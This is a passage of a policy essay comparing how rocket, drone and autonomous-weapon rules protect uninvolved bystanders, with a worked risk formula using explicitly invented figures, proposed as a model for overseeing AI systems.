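Users can sometimes make an operator account for their risks by refusing to buy or demanding better terms. The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price* gives the example of workers in dangerous jobs, who can get higher wages if they know the hazards. It recommends that regulators look for risks that people misunderstand and risks that market decisions leave out. A pedestrian has no contract with a taxi company and gets no compensation for the added danger.

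Liability can make operators pay for the harm they cause, and where it works well, the incentive argument for oversight is weaker. It works badly if victims don't know who harmed them or the operator can't pay. But bystanders have skewed incentives too. *Risk Within Reason* warns that extravagance is likely when the people who bear a risk don't share the cost of reducing it. If residents could demand a human monitor in every taxi at the company's expense, they would have little reason not to. The incentive argument is therefore a good reason to have an outside body set the level of oversight, rather than leaving it to operators or bystanders alone.

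### Starr's factor of 1,000

These arguments leave open how much more protection outsiders should get. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, published the best-known estimate in *Science* in 1969. He used past accident records to infer which risks American society had been willing to tolerate, and plotted the risk of death from various activities against their benefits, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary risks. He concluded from the gap between the curves that the public would accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones (quoted in Otway and Cohen, *Revealed Preferences*, 1975).

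The curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. (Commercial aviation is also an odd choice, since hardly anyone is forced to board a plane.)

Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to the same data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power 1.8. For involuntary ones, excluding natural hazards, it rose with roughly the sixth power. Curves with such different slopes cross, so the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is not constant. With those exponents, each doubling of the benefit divides it by about 18. The data points were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but another reasonable method gave about $100.

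Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio drawn from these data speculative, though they agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk seem to affect whether people accept it. Starr had been more cautious than many who cited him. In a 1970 letter, he told the biologist Joshua Lederberg that the analysis was approximate and exploratory and that he had not tried to advocate any social criteria. Accident records also include risks that people had no power to refuse, so even a precise ratio wouldn't necessarily show which risks people accept.

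### Bystanders in medical research

Medical research has much longer experience of protecting people who agree to a risk than people who don't. A statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) distinguished the risks that gene-splicing experiments posed to laboratory staff from those they posed to the wider population, and held that the people at risk must have a say in the decision. Yet the federal research regulations, according to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, mention only a duty to minimise risks to research subjects. Steel reports that current US standards set no specific limit on the risk a study may impose on non-participants and do not require their consent.

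A 2016 proposal exposed this gap. Researchers wanted to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. The volunteers could have infected others, for instance through sex or mosquito bites, and Zika can cause severe brain damage in a fetus. Seema Shah, a bioethicist, chaired a panel that advised the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on whether such a trial could be ethical.

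The panel assessed the risks to volunteers and to third parties separately in its report, which was published by NIAID, the NIH's infectious-disease institute. One serious danger to volunteers was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. The best estimates were 1.1 to 2.3 cases per 10,000 infections, and researchers could reduce the danger by excluding people at higher risk and monitoring the rest. *NIH ethics panel vetoes Zika human infection trials* reports that the panel found the known risks comparable to those of early drug trials in healthy people, although a high social benefit would still be needed to justify them.

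The panel held that the risk to third parties had to be close to zero, a far stricter standard than for informed volunteers, because third parties generally can't know about the risk, protect themselves or consent. Nobody understood Zika's transmission well enough to promise so low a risk, and the NIH put the trial on hold.

In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018), Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues drew on their work for the panel to argue that research oversight handles risks to bystanders poorly. Shah gives two reasons in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*. Institutional review boards, the committees that must approve studies on people, are responsible only for the subjects, and scientists may overlook bystanders because there is no accepted "trigger" for identifying a risk to them.

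The group proposed an oversight trigger. Funding agencies would look out for "substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves", and for studies whose risks are contentious and whose value to society depends heavily on circumstances. A small panel drawn from a national pool of ethicists, clinicians, scientists and others would review these proposals before they went ahead and publish its opinion. The panel might recommend keeping volunteers in hotel rooms while they are infectious, or running the study where no mosquitoes can carry the disease. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that strict isolation can bring the risk to third parties near zero but places significant burdens on participants.

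Some philosophers doubt that bystanders have a stronger claim than research subjects. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues that researchers must normally get their subjects' consent because they use them as a means, whereas they may endanger bystanders without using them. Hanser (2020), in *Risky research and bystander consent*, sees no quick answer and warns against dismissing bystanders' rights merely because they are bystanders. Walen's distinction matters for whether researchers must ask permission, but less for how carefully they should prevent injuries, since an infection harms a child just as much whether or not researchers were using the child.

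People also disagree about what to compare the risk with. In interviews for *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* about places where the disease was already common, an African scientist thought a small additional risk to third parties was arguably insignificant, while a researcher from a high-income country stressed unlikely but severe outcomes. Driverless taxis raise the same problem, because many of them replace cars that people would have driven. A regulator deciding whether to allow the taxis at all should compare them with human drivers. When it decides whether to add a human check, it should consider how much harm the check would prevent, even if the taxis are already safer than the cars they replaced.

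### Who counts as a bystander

Someone who gets into a driverless taxi has agreed to the ordinary risks of a car journey, and is therefore a user. But people can consent only to risks they know about. If the company has discovered that its cars brake late in heavy rain and has told nobody, the passenger hasn't agreed to that danger, and neither has a pedestrian. It makes sense to count the passenger as a bystander when assessing the risk from that defect.

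A rejected job applicant chose to apply but may not have known that software would rank the applications. Even an applicant who knew could probably have avoided the software only by giving up the chance of the job. The narrow version of the bystander rule excludes applicants, yet the reasons for protecting outsiders apply almost equally to them. They have barely consented, they impose no similar risk on the employer, and the employer barely notices when it loses a good candidate it never met. This favours the broad version of the rule wherever people cannot realistically refuse.

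The recipient of an email from somebody else's AI agent is a bystander, but the risk to them depends on the email. A badly worded invitation wastes a minute of their time, while a false accusation sent to their employer could get them fired. Wearable sensors in medical studies can also affect bystanders. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* points out that a participant's microphone, camera or location tracker can pick up others nearby. These people don't meet the definition of a human subject, so a review board may not consider their rights. One participant worried that a GPS device could create legal trouble for undocumented people travelling with the wearer. The harm could be severe even though nobody is in physical danger.

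A user's child can ride in the taxi without having consented to the risk. *Does benefit justify research with children?* treats research on children as part of the wider problem of imposing risk without consent. A parent's permission isn't the child's, so under the consent argument the child belongs with the bystanders. The incentive argument is weaker here because parents usually care about their children's safety, although they can't guard against a defect they don't know about.

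The definition of a bystander is hardest to apply to disinformation. Suppose an automated campaign reaches ten million people who never asked for it. All of them are bystanders, but most will ignore it, some will pass it on and few could show any injury. The campaign may damage an election or trust in a vaccine, and a regulator who only added up the harms to individual readers could miss that damage. The bystander rule can still apply, but the regulator would have to estimate this wider damage separately.

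### A formula for the risk

A formula can show what a regulator would need to estimate. Let

H = n × p × (1 − c) × k × s

where H is the expected harm to bystanders over a year, n is the number of actions the system takes and p is the share of them that are harmful errors. The catch rate is c, so a share of (1 − c) gets through. Each uncaught error exposes an average of k bystanders, and s is the average severity for each of them, including those who escape unhurt. If a death counts as 1, a one-in-20 chance of death gives s = 0.05. H is an expectation value, which Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists among the common technical meanings of "risk".

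To decide whether oversight is necessary, a regulator should first calculate the harm if nobody checked, with the catch rate c set to zero. This harm is H₀ = n × p × k × s. A check with catch rate c then prevents c × H₀ of it.

This table applies the formula to the four running cases, and all its numbers are invented. The spreadsheet assistant appears twice because its risk depends on where people use it.

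| | n (a year) | p | k | s | H₀, no check | c | H, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump, 10,000 wearers | 730 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Driverless taxi fleet | 1 million trips | 1 in 50,000 | 2 | 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spreadsheet assistant, household budgets | 10 million | 1 in 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Spreadsheet assistant, hospital dosing | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
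| Strike-target software | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.6 | 40 |

The pump makes 200 adjustments a day for each wearer, of which 73 a year are harmful errors. Only one in a hundred of these errors endangers somebody else, perhaps because the wearer is driving. The strike-target software makes 50 harmful errors a year, and the officer stops 30 of them. Each of the other 20 exposes four civilians to harm with a severity of 0.5, so the severity-weighted total is 40 a year (20 × 4 × 0.5).

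Autonomy affects H through n and c rather than through a term of its own. A system that doesn't wait for people can act more often, which raises n, and removing a person lowers c because the errors that person would have caught go through. If the strike software could act without the officer, c would fall from 0.6 to 0 and H would rise from 40 to 100. If it also handled 5,000 targets a year because nobody had to approve them, H would reach 500. To bring H back to 40, the error rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.4%.

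In the household budget, autonomy makes no difference to bystanders. Letting the assistant enter formulas without asking could remove the check and multiply the number of errors by ten, but H would stay at zero because k is zero. If the officer approved every target without looking, c would fall to 0 and H would rise to 100, as if the strike software acted alone. The software would still appear less autonomous than software that fired by itself, but the officer's approvals would protect nobody unless they at least slowed the software down.

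By this formula, better checking does the most good where H₀ is largest, because each percentage point added to the catch rate prevents one-hundredth of H₀. That is 1 death or its equivalent per year for the strike software, 0.02 for the taxis and less than 0.0004 for the pump. These figures assume that reviewers catch severe errors as often as mild ones. If the officer mostly catches obvious mistakes in empty areas, a catch rate of 60% will prevent much less than 60% of the harm, and only measurement could reveal the difference.

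### What a total can miss

An H of 1 could mean that a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death, or that one identifiable person is certain to die. Most people would object more to the certain death. Lecture slides from KTH, the Stockholm technical university where Hansson worked, criticise assessments based only on probabilities and outcomes because they leave out rights, consent, equity and agency.

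*The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) examines a related dispute within contractualism, the view that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. If people judge a risk before they know the outcome, each of a million people exposed to it faces only a tiny danger, which a modest benefit might justify. If they judge it by what happens, the person who dies has a very strong complaint. The paper argues that the second view is defensible, although it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. A regulator can avoid the worst cases without settling the dispute by capping both the risk to any one person and the total risk. Rocket licensing in the United States already sets both limits.

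Sometimes nobody can estimate k because nobody knows who might be exposed. Fletcher describes a Utah case, *Madsen v. East Jordan Irrigation Co.*, in which a company's blasting frightened mother mink on a farm into killing 230 of their young. The farmer lost because the court thought nobody could have anticipated the minks' reaction. Victims whom nobody foresaw may therefore get no compensation, which makes precautions more important.

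The Zika panel faced a similar lack of knowledge and treated it as a reason to learn more before going ahead. A regulator could likewise assume a high k until the operator produces evidence for a lower one or limits what the system can reach. An agent that can email only three named colleagues has a small k whatever it writes, provided the colleagues don't forward its messages. This approach will delay some harmless systems, which is easier to defend when the possible injuries are severe.

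Operators have a motive to choose low numbers, and because the estimates are multiplied together, small reductions compound. A taxi company that halves its estimates of p, k and s will report an H₀ of 0.25 instead of 2, even though each estimate may look reasonable on its own. Shah and colleagues' proposal addresses this by having reviewers from outside the research team assess the danger. The same principle would require operators to hand over incident records and let someone else do the calculation. Autonomy scores can be manipulated too, because a developer can add an approval button that people press without reading. But the bystander test requires more estimates, which gives operators more room to be optimistic.

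Users need protection too, and they often consent to risks they don't fully understand. UW Medicine cites surveys in which many trial participants had done so. A regulator could multiply harm to users by a weight w between 0 and 1, then add it to the harm to bystanders. Suppose each of the pump's 73 errors has a severity of 0.05 for the wearer, and each of the taxis' 20 errors has the same severity for one passenger. The totals are then about 0.04 + 3.65w for the pump and 2 + w for the taxis.

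With w at one-thousandth, as a literal reading of Starr would suggest, the taxis are about 50 times as dangerous as the pump. With w at 1, the pump is more dangerous, with a total of 3.7 against the taxis' 3. The two are equally dangerous at a weight of about 0.74, and neither Starr's data nor the arguments about consent are precise enough to show which side of that figure the weight should fall on. The weight should probably vary with how well users understand the risk and how easily they can stop. Even at a weight of 0.1, wearers would account for about ten times as much of the pump's total as bystanders, which is reason enough for someone to review its software before it goes on sale.

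## Drone and rocket rules that count uninvolved people

Under Part 450 of the US federal regulations on aviation and space, a company may launch a rocket only if the risk to the public stays within fixed numerical limits, whether a pilot, a ground crew or a computer controls the rocket. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which also licenses launches, announced in March that all launch and reentry licensing would now fall under Part 450 (FAA, 2026).

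### A limit for the public and a limit for each person

The eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, part of the US government's online regulations, measure risk in expected casualties, meaning deaths or serious injuries. A launch may carry at most 0.0001 expected casualties for the public as a whole, or an average of one per 10,000 launches. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. These limits cover falling debris, toxic release and blast. Separately, the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft may not exceed one in a million.

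A launch can meet either limit and still exceed the other. If it exposed 1,000 people to a one-in-a-million chance each, everyone would be within the individual limit, but the total of 0.001 would be ten times the collective limit. If it endangered only one person, with a chance of one in 20,000, the total would be half the collective limit, but that person's risk would be 50 times the individual limit.

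But both limits apply per launch and don't tighten as launches become more frequent. Someone living near a pad with 100 launches a year could legally face an annual risk of about one in 10,000.

Looser limits apply to "neighboring operations personnel", people who do essential work at the same site or an adjacent one but have no part in the launch. The limit for the whole group is 0.0002 expected casualties, twice the public's, and the limit for each person is a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty, ten times the public's. These workers know about the launch and have chosen to work somewhere hazardous, so they fall between bystanders and participants. The tenfold difference is far smaller than Starr's factor of 1,000 for voluntary risks, though a worker who needs the job hardly counts as a volunteer in Starr's sense.

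To show that it meets the limits, a company has to work out where the rocket could go if it malfunctioned, how it would break up and where the pieces would land. It then estimates how many people would be there and how well buildings or vehicles would protect them. It must also estimate the probability of failure. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, that estimate has to reflect the record of earlier rockets that other developers built in similar circumstances, so a new company can't assume that its design works. If the risk exceeds the limits, the company can change the route or clear people from the danger area.

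Part 450 can also require safeguards against unlikely failures. It uses conditional expected casualties, the number of casualties expected if a particular failure happens. If that number exceeds 0.001 for any foreseeable failure over an area the company doesn't control, the company must either be able to abort the flight or convince the FAA that the rocket has proved reliable enough. If the company relies on aborting and the number exceeds 0.01, the abort system needs a design reliability of 99.9%, at 95% confidence. This measure largely avoids the circularity in the bystander rule, because the company calculates the harm as though the failure had already happened.

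The ground-based part of the abort system is optional, so a computer aboard the rocket may end the flight without human approval. The company must also set its abort limits so that destroying the rocket doesn't endanger the public more than letting it fly on, which a rule requiring only a stop button would not ensure.

Some human roles are fixed, and their duties don't grow with a rocket's autonomy. Every launch needs a mission director, who gives final approval, and a safety official, who can examine all of the company's safety operations and take concerns directly to the director.

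Something like autonomy does matter in the rules for software. The company must grade each safety-related software item by how much control it has over hazards to the public and how severe those hazards are. More critical items need more rigorous development and testing, and a team independent of the developers must test any safety-critical ones. Software that controls something harmless to the public would not need this scrutiny, even if it ran autonomously.

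### The people on board

The rules set no casualty limit for passengers on the same rocket. Under the eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006), the company must tell passengers in writing about the known hazards and the vehicle's safety record, and that there are also unknown hazards and the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers can ask questions before they sign a consent form that names the vehicle. Crew members must train so that the vehicle will not harm the public, and pilots must practise directing it away from people in case the crew has to abandon it.

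This looks like the argument from consent put into law, but Congress also wanted to help the industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), a 2004 law restricted the FAA from regulating occupants' safety so that a young industry could develop with fewer burdens. Congress has extended the restriction several times, most recently to 1 January 2028. The FAA can still act against a design or practice that has caused serious injury or contributed to a dangerous event. RAND, a research organisation, recommended in 2023 that Congress let the restriction expire. In 2025, a committee that the FAA convened to gather the industry's views saw no urgent need for a new framework. The restriction has lasted partly for commercial reasons, so its survival is weak evidence that disclosure protects passengers well enough.

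### How SORA turns population into duties

European drone law, in Regulation 2019/947, treats bystanders as uninvolved if they take no part in the operation or don't know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. Those who do take part should give informed consent and explicitly agree to participate, according to *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. So a farmworker who has heard the briefing and agreed to stay counts as involved, unlike a walker crossing the same field.

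The regulation has three categories of operation. The open category covers drones under 25 kg that stay within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres, and needs no prior authorisation. Its subcategories depend largely on the drone's weight and its distance from uninvolved people. In the middle category, called specific, an operator normally needs an authorisation supported by a risk assessment. The certified category, which includes carrying passengers, is regulated much like ordinary aviation.

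An international group of aviation authorities developed the main method for that assessment, the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adopted version 2.5 as a non-binding way to show compliance, and version 2.0 also remains in force. SORA aims for fewer than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours, so that drones pose no more risk to outsiders than crewed aircraft do. It doesn't cover dangerous cargo such as munitions, so armed drones need other rules.

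SORA has ten steps:

1. The operator describes the flight and the area it will cover.
2. A table gives a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density in that area. The area includes a buffer where the drone could crash.
3. The operator may subtract points for measures that reduce the danger on the ground. One point corresponds to roughly a tenfold reduction in risk.
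4. The operator finds an air risk class, from a to d, for the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft.
5. Restrictions on where or when the drone flies can lower the air risk class.
6. The operator arranges for the drone to detect and avoid whatever traffic remains, or for people to watch for it.
7. A second table combines the ground and air classes into an assurance level, from I to VI.
8. The operator works out how securely the drone must stay inside its area, given the people outside it.
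9. The assurance level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, such as maintenance, crew training and reliable design.
10. The operator collects the evidence for the authority.

A higher assurance level means that the drone may go out of control less often. The target is one death per million hours. In an almost empty area where one crash in 100,000 would kill somebody, the drone could go out of control once every ten hours and still meet that target. In a crowded place where every crash would kill one person, the limit would be once every million hours.

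The standard of proof also rises with the level of the requirement. At the low level, the operator declares that it has met the objective. At the medium level, it normally has to supply evidence. At the high level, the authority or a body it designates checks that the operator has met the objective.

### One drone over a farm and a crowd

The example drone weighs 1 kg, measures less than a metre across and has a top speed of 25 metres per second. It flies the same pattern with the same autopilot, first over large farm fields and then over an open-air crowd. The third column of figures shows the effect of adding a parachute that EASA has verified to the highest standard, which lowers the ground risk class by two points.

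| | Farm fields | Crowd | Crowd, with verified parachute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | Under 5 | Over 50,000 | Over 50,000 |
| Final ground risk class | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Assurance level | II | VI | IV |
| Objectives needing no proof | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Objectives at low standard | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Objectives at medium standard | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Objectives at high standard | 0 | 17 | 4 |
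| Evidence for the drone's design | Designer's statement | EASA type certificate | EASA design verification report |

The farm flight is at level II if crewed aircraft are uncommon there (air class b), and at level I if they are almost never there. The flight over the crowd is at level VI in any airspace. The parachute lowers it to level IV unless the air risk is in the highest class.

The operator can declare that the crew is trained and fit to fly over the farm, but an outside body has to check both before a flight over the crowd. That body also has to check two protections against crew mistakes, which the operator doesn't have to demonstrate for the farm flight. One automatically stops a bad command from pushing the drone beyond its safe flying limits, and the other lets the drone recover from human error. Greater danger to bystanders therefore leads to stricter requirements for the crew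 and for the automation that corrects its mistakes. The autonomy rule would treat the two flights alike because the autopilot is the same.

People outside the flight area also count. If 60,000 people gathered within a kilometre of the farm flight, the operator would have to meet a medium rather than a low standard for keeping the drone inside its area.

### American categories and Part 108

Part 107, the main US rule for small drones, covers drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and has allowed some flights over people since 2021, as Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* explains. It divides those flights into four categories, mostly by how badly the drone could hurt someone.

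| Category | Condition for the drone | Main limit over people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 0.55 pounds (250 g), with no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin | Sustained flight over open-air assemblies only with remote identification |
| 2 | Injury less severe than from a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, and no such exposed parts | Same as category 1 |
| 3 | The same test at 25 foot-pounds, and no such exposed parts | No flight over open-air assemblies, and sustained flight over other unprotected outsiders only at restricted sites where everyone has had notice |
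| 4 | An FAA airworthiness certificate that allows flight over people | Same as category 1, plus the limits in the drone's approved manual |

Eleven foot-pounds is about 15 joules, the energy of a 1 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres, and 25 foot-pounds is about 34 joules. A drone that crumples on impact may carry more energy than its threshold and still pass, because the test limits the injury it would cause. The thresholds limit severity (s in the earlier formula) and the restrictions on crowds limit how many people an error can reach (k), but neither measures how often the drone fails.

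Part 107 also requires human involvement regardless of who is below, even over an empty desert. The pilot must be able to direct the drone and may command only one at a time without a waiver. With limited exceptions, the drone must also stay within human sight, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the visual line of sight without the case-by-case waivers that operators need now, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the training company Pilot Institute, describes autonomous flights with minimal human supervision and certificates that vary with population density. These changes would move American rules towards the bystander test by giving more weight to the number of people below and less to constant supervision.

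The proposal would also change right-of-way rules by requiring crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to these drones in some circumstances, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The exceptions include flights near airports and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, pilots uninvolved in the drone's operation would share responsibility for avoiding a collision.

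Part 108 is not yet in force and is still under White House review. The FAA sent the final version for review on 10 July 2026 but missed the 7 December deadline for issuing it, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

### Where autonomy still matters

Europe's open category excludes autonomous operations, which the regulation defines as flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. In the specific category, EASA accepts that a highly automated drone may fly without letting the pilot intervene. Autonomy is not an input to SORA's ground risk table or assurance level. But when something goes wrong, SORA still requires the remote crew to try to return the flight to normal as soon as practically possible.

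SORA also counts human observation as one safety measure among several. Having the crew watch the ground can lower the ground risk class by one point, half as much as the best parachute. Keeping the drone in sight can lower the air risk class by one, though never to the lowest class. EASA assumes that an observer can't spot other aircraft more than about 3.7 km away, and any warning should reach the pilot within 15 seconds.

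SORA allows one crew to fly several drones. For light shows, EASA recommends looking for failures that could affect many drones at once. This directly addresses the danger of the same error occurring in many drones, whereas a limit of one drone per pilot reduces that danger only by limiting how many drones fly.

### What makes the calculation possible

SORA depends on knowing roughly where people are. EASA recommends public population maps that cover the whole EU, and SORA suggests a grid of 200 by 200 metres for flights up to about 150 metres high. Maps drawn from census data may show a shopping district as empty even though it fills up every day. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, an article by the consultancy Egis, describes the opposite error, in which the method makes a flight look riskier than it is. But an operator can check a doubtful map by visiting the site and counting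 people.

Most of the rest comes from physics. A drone's size and speed indicate how much ground a crash could affect, and its speed also limits how far it can stray. Under SORA, the operator considers people as far away as the drone could fly in three minutes, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. The drone in the example could cover 4.5 km in that time, so its operator uses the 5 km minimum. Deaths from crashes are also easy to count, and EASA thinks they almost never go unreported.

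Some software comes close to meeting these conditions. A driverless taxi has a known weight and top speed and runs on mapped streets, and a hospital knows which patients depend on its dosing spreadsheet. An AI agent with open web access has no comparable limit on its reach, and no map shows who will receive its messages. Its likely harms include privacy breaches and financial losses, which SORA leaves to other assessments because it counts only deaths. Its past record may also be a poor guide, because a developer can replace the underlying model overnight, while a rocket's failure estimate relies on earlier flights of the same or similar vehicles. A drone that loses power should come down inside its buffer, but shutting down an agent may not end the danger, because that does not recall the messages it has already sent.

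## Weapons: rules about autonomy and rules about who may be hit

SORA does not cover drones that carry munitions. The main US policy on those is Directive 3000.09, which starts from autonomy, so a weapon that selects its own targets generally needs approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also covers guided missiles and other armed vehicles, but not mines, cyber weapons or unarmed machines. American forces have separate rules for individual strikes, and the number of civilians likely to die can determine who must approve a strike.

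### Who selects the target

The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if the military intends it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, selected by an operator (the person running the weapon). The weapon may still find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and choose when to fire. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

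Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", the weapon is operator-supervised but still autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop.

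These definitions are harder to apply than they look. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to strike a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether a person has selected the targets.

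The category also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack, so the military can treat the drones as semi-autonomous. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same senior reviews as an autonomous weapon, and commanders may not switch it to an unapproved use. But the difference between the modes may be a software setting, which makes the category easy to change in the field and hard for an outsider to check.

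The directive would not require senior review of the strike-target software from the four running cases. If the software counts as part of a weapon system, the officer's selection makes that system semi-autonomous. Otherwise, the directive does not apply. This is a large gap, because software can shape a strike long before anyone aims a weapon. Just Security says that AI has already automated or advised on these earlier steps in the war in Iran, and that AI agents for planning operations have no clear place in the Pentagon's categories.

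The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander could exercise judgement by approving each shot, or by choosing an area and a two-hour window for a weapon that then works alone. That flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both torpedoes and missile defences, but it leaves few grounds for calling any particular arrangement inappropriate.

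### Two reviews before anyone uses the weapon

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding (making it available for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the head of research and engineering at the first review and the head of acquisition at the second. The officials must verify different things at each review.

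| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judgement** | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| **Time and place** | The weapon finishes its attack within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks for input | No separate check |
| **People and things that are not targets** | The design and planned use account for the risks to them | No separate check |
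| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions |
| **Law** | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Autonomy triggers the reviews, but the officials must also consider who could get hurt. The standard of testing must suit the possible consequences of an "unintended engagement", a term that includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. The 2023 text added the check on risks to non-targets.

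Unlike the checks for rocket launches, none of these checks sets a numerical limit. The directive requires the Pentagon to reduce failures to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A fixed limit is harder to set in war, because the enemy is trying to cause failures and not attacking can also lead to deaths. Still, two panels could reach opposite decisions from the same test results without either breaking the rule.

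Under the directive, an approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, mission, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Moving a weapon from open desert to a city could therefore require new approval even if its code hadn't changed. This brings the directive closer to SORA, but SORA's population table determines when an operator's duties change, while the Pentagon decides which changes are substantial.

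Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quoted a Pentagon spokesperson who would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to limit waivers, which the deputy secretary of defence can grant for urgent military need.

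The 2012 version of the directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause omits that restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers that also deals with legal reviews, as described in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

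### Exemptions that depend on the target

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior reviews, though they still go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. Three of the four may select only "materiel", which broadly means military equipment.

| Exempt weapon | What it may attack | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | People or equipment | Any, provided that an operator selects the targets |
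| Operator-supervised | Equipment only | Defending bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle one by one |
| Operator-supervised | Equipment only | Defending deployed vehicles or vessels that have no crew aboard |
| Autonomous | Equipment only | Force that is neither lethal nor physical, such as jamming |

The first exemption depends only on autonomy, but the others depend partly on the target, so two equally autonomous weapons can have different review requirements. A supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a ship is exempt, but the same gun would need both senior reviews if its software could also select sailors as targets.

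The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already distinguished between people and equipment. It let supervised weapons defend crewed bases and vehicles without senior officials' approval, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Those officials could still approve a weapon that selected humans. The 2023 text replaced the exception for humans with a requirement that the targets be materiel. The result is the same for most weapons, though a system that attacked buildings might have been exempt under the 2012 text but not under the 2023 text.

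The larger change in 2023 was the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop, as long as the robot's defences aimed at equipment. The new text also dropped an explicit 2012 rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles be designed not to start choosing new targets if they lost contact with their operators. The definition of "semi-autonomous" still implies this, but it depends on what the military intends rather than on the weapon's design. Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original policy, noted in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the new text was the first major revision in a decade.

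The kind of target is a rough guide to the danger for bystanders. Something that moves as fast and as recognisably as an incoming missile is unlikely to be civilian, while a person holding a metal object could be a soldier or a farmer. But equipment often has people inside. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. A supervised air-defence system firing at aircraft fits the present exemption well, so an exemption for equipment can't be justified by assuming that nobody will die.

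The risk to bystanders also depends on location. Debris from an intercepted missile could kill people in a port but would fall harmlessly in the open sea. The 2012 and 2023 exemptions do not require the area to be free of civilians.

### Expected civilian deaths and the rank of the approver

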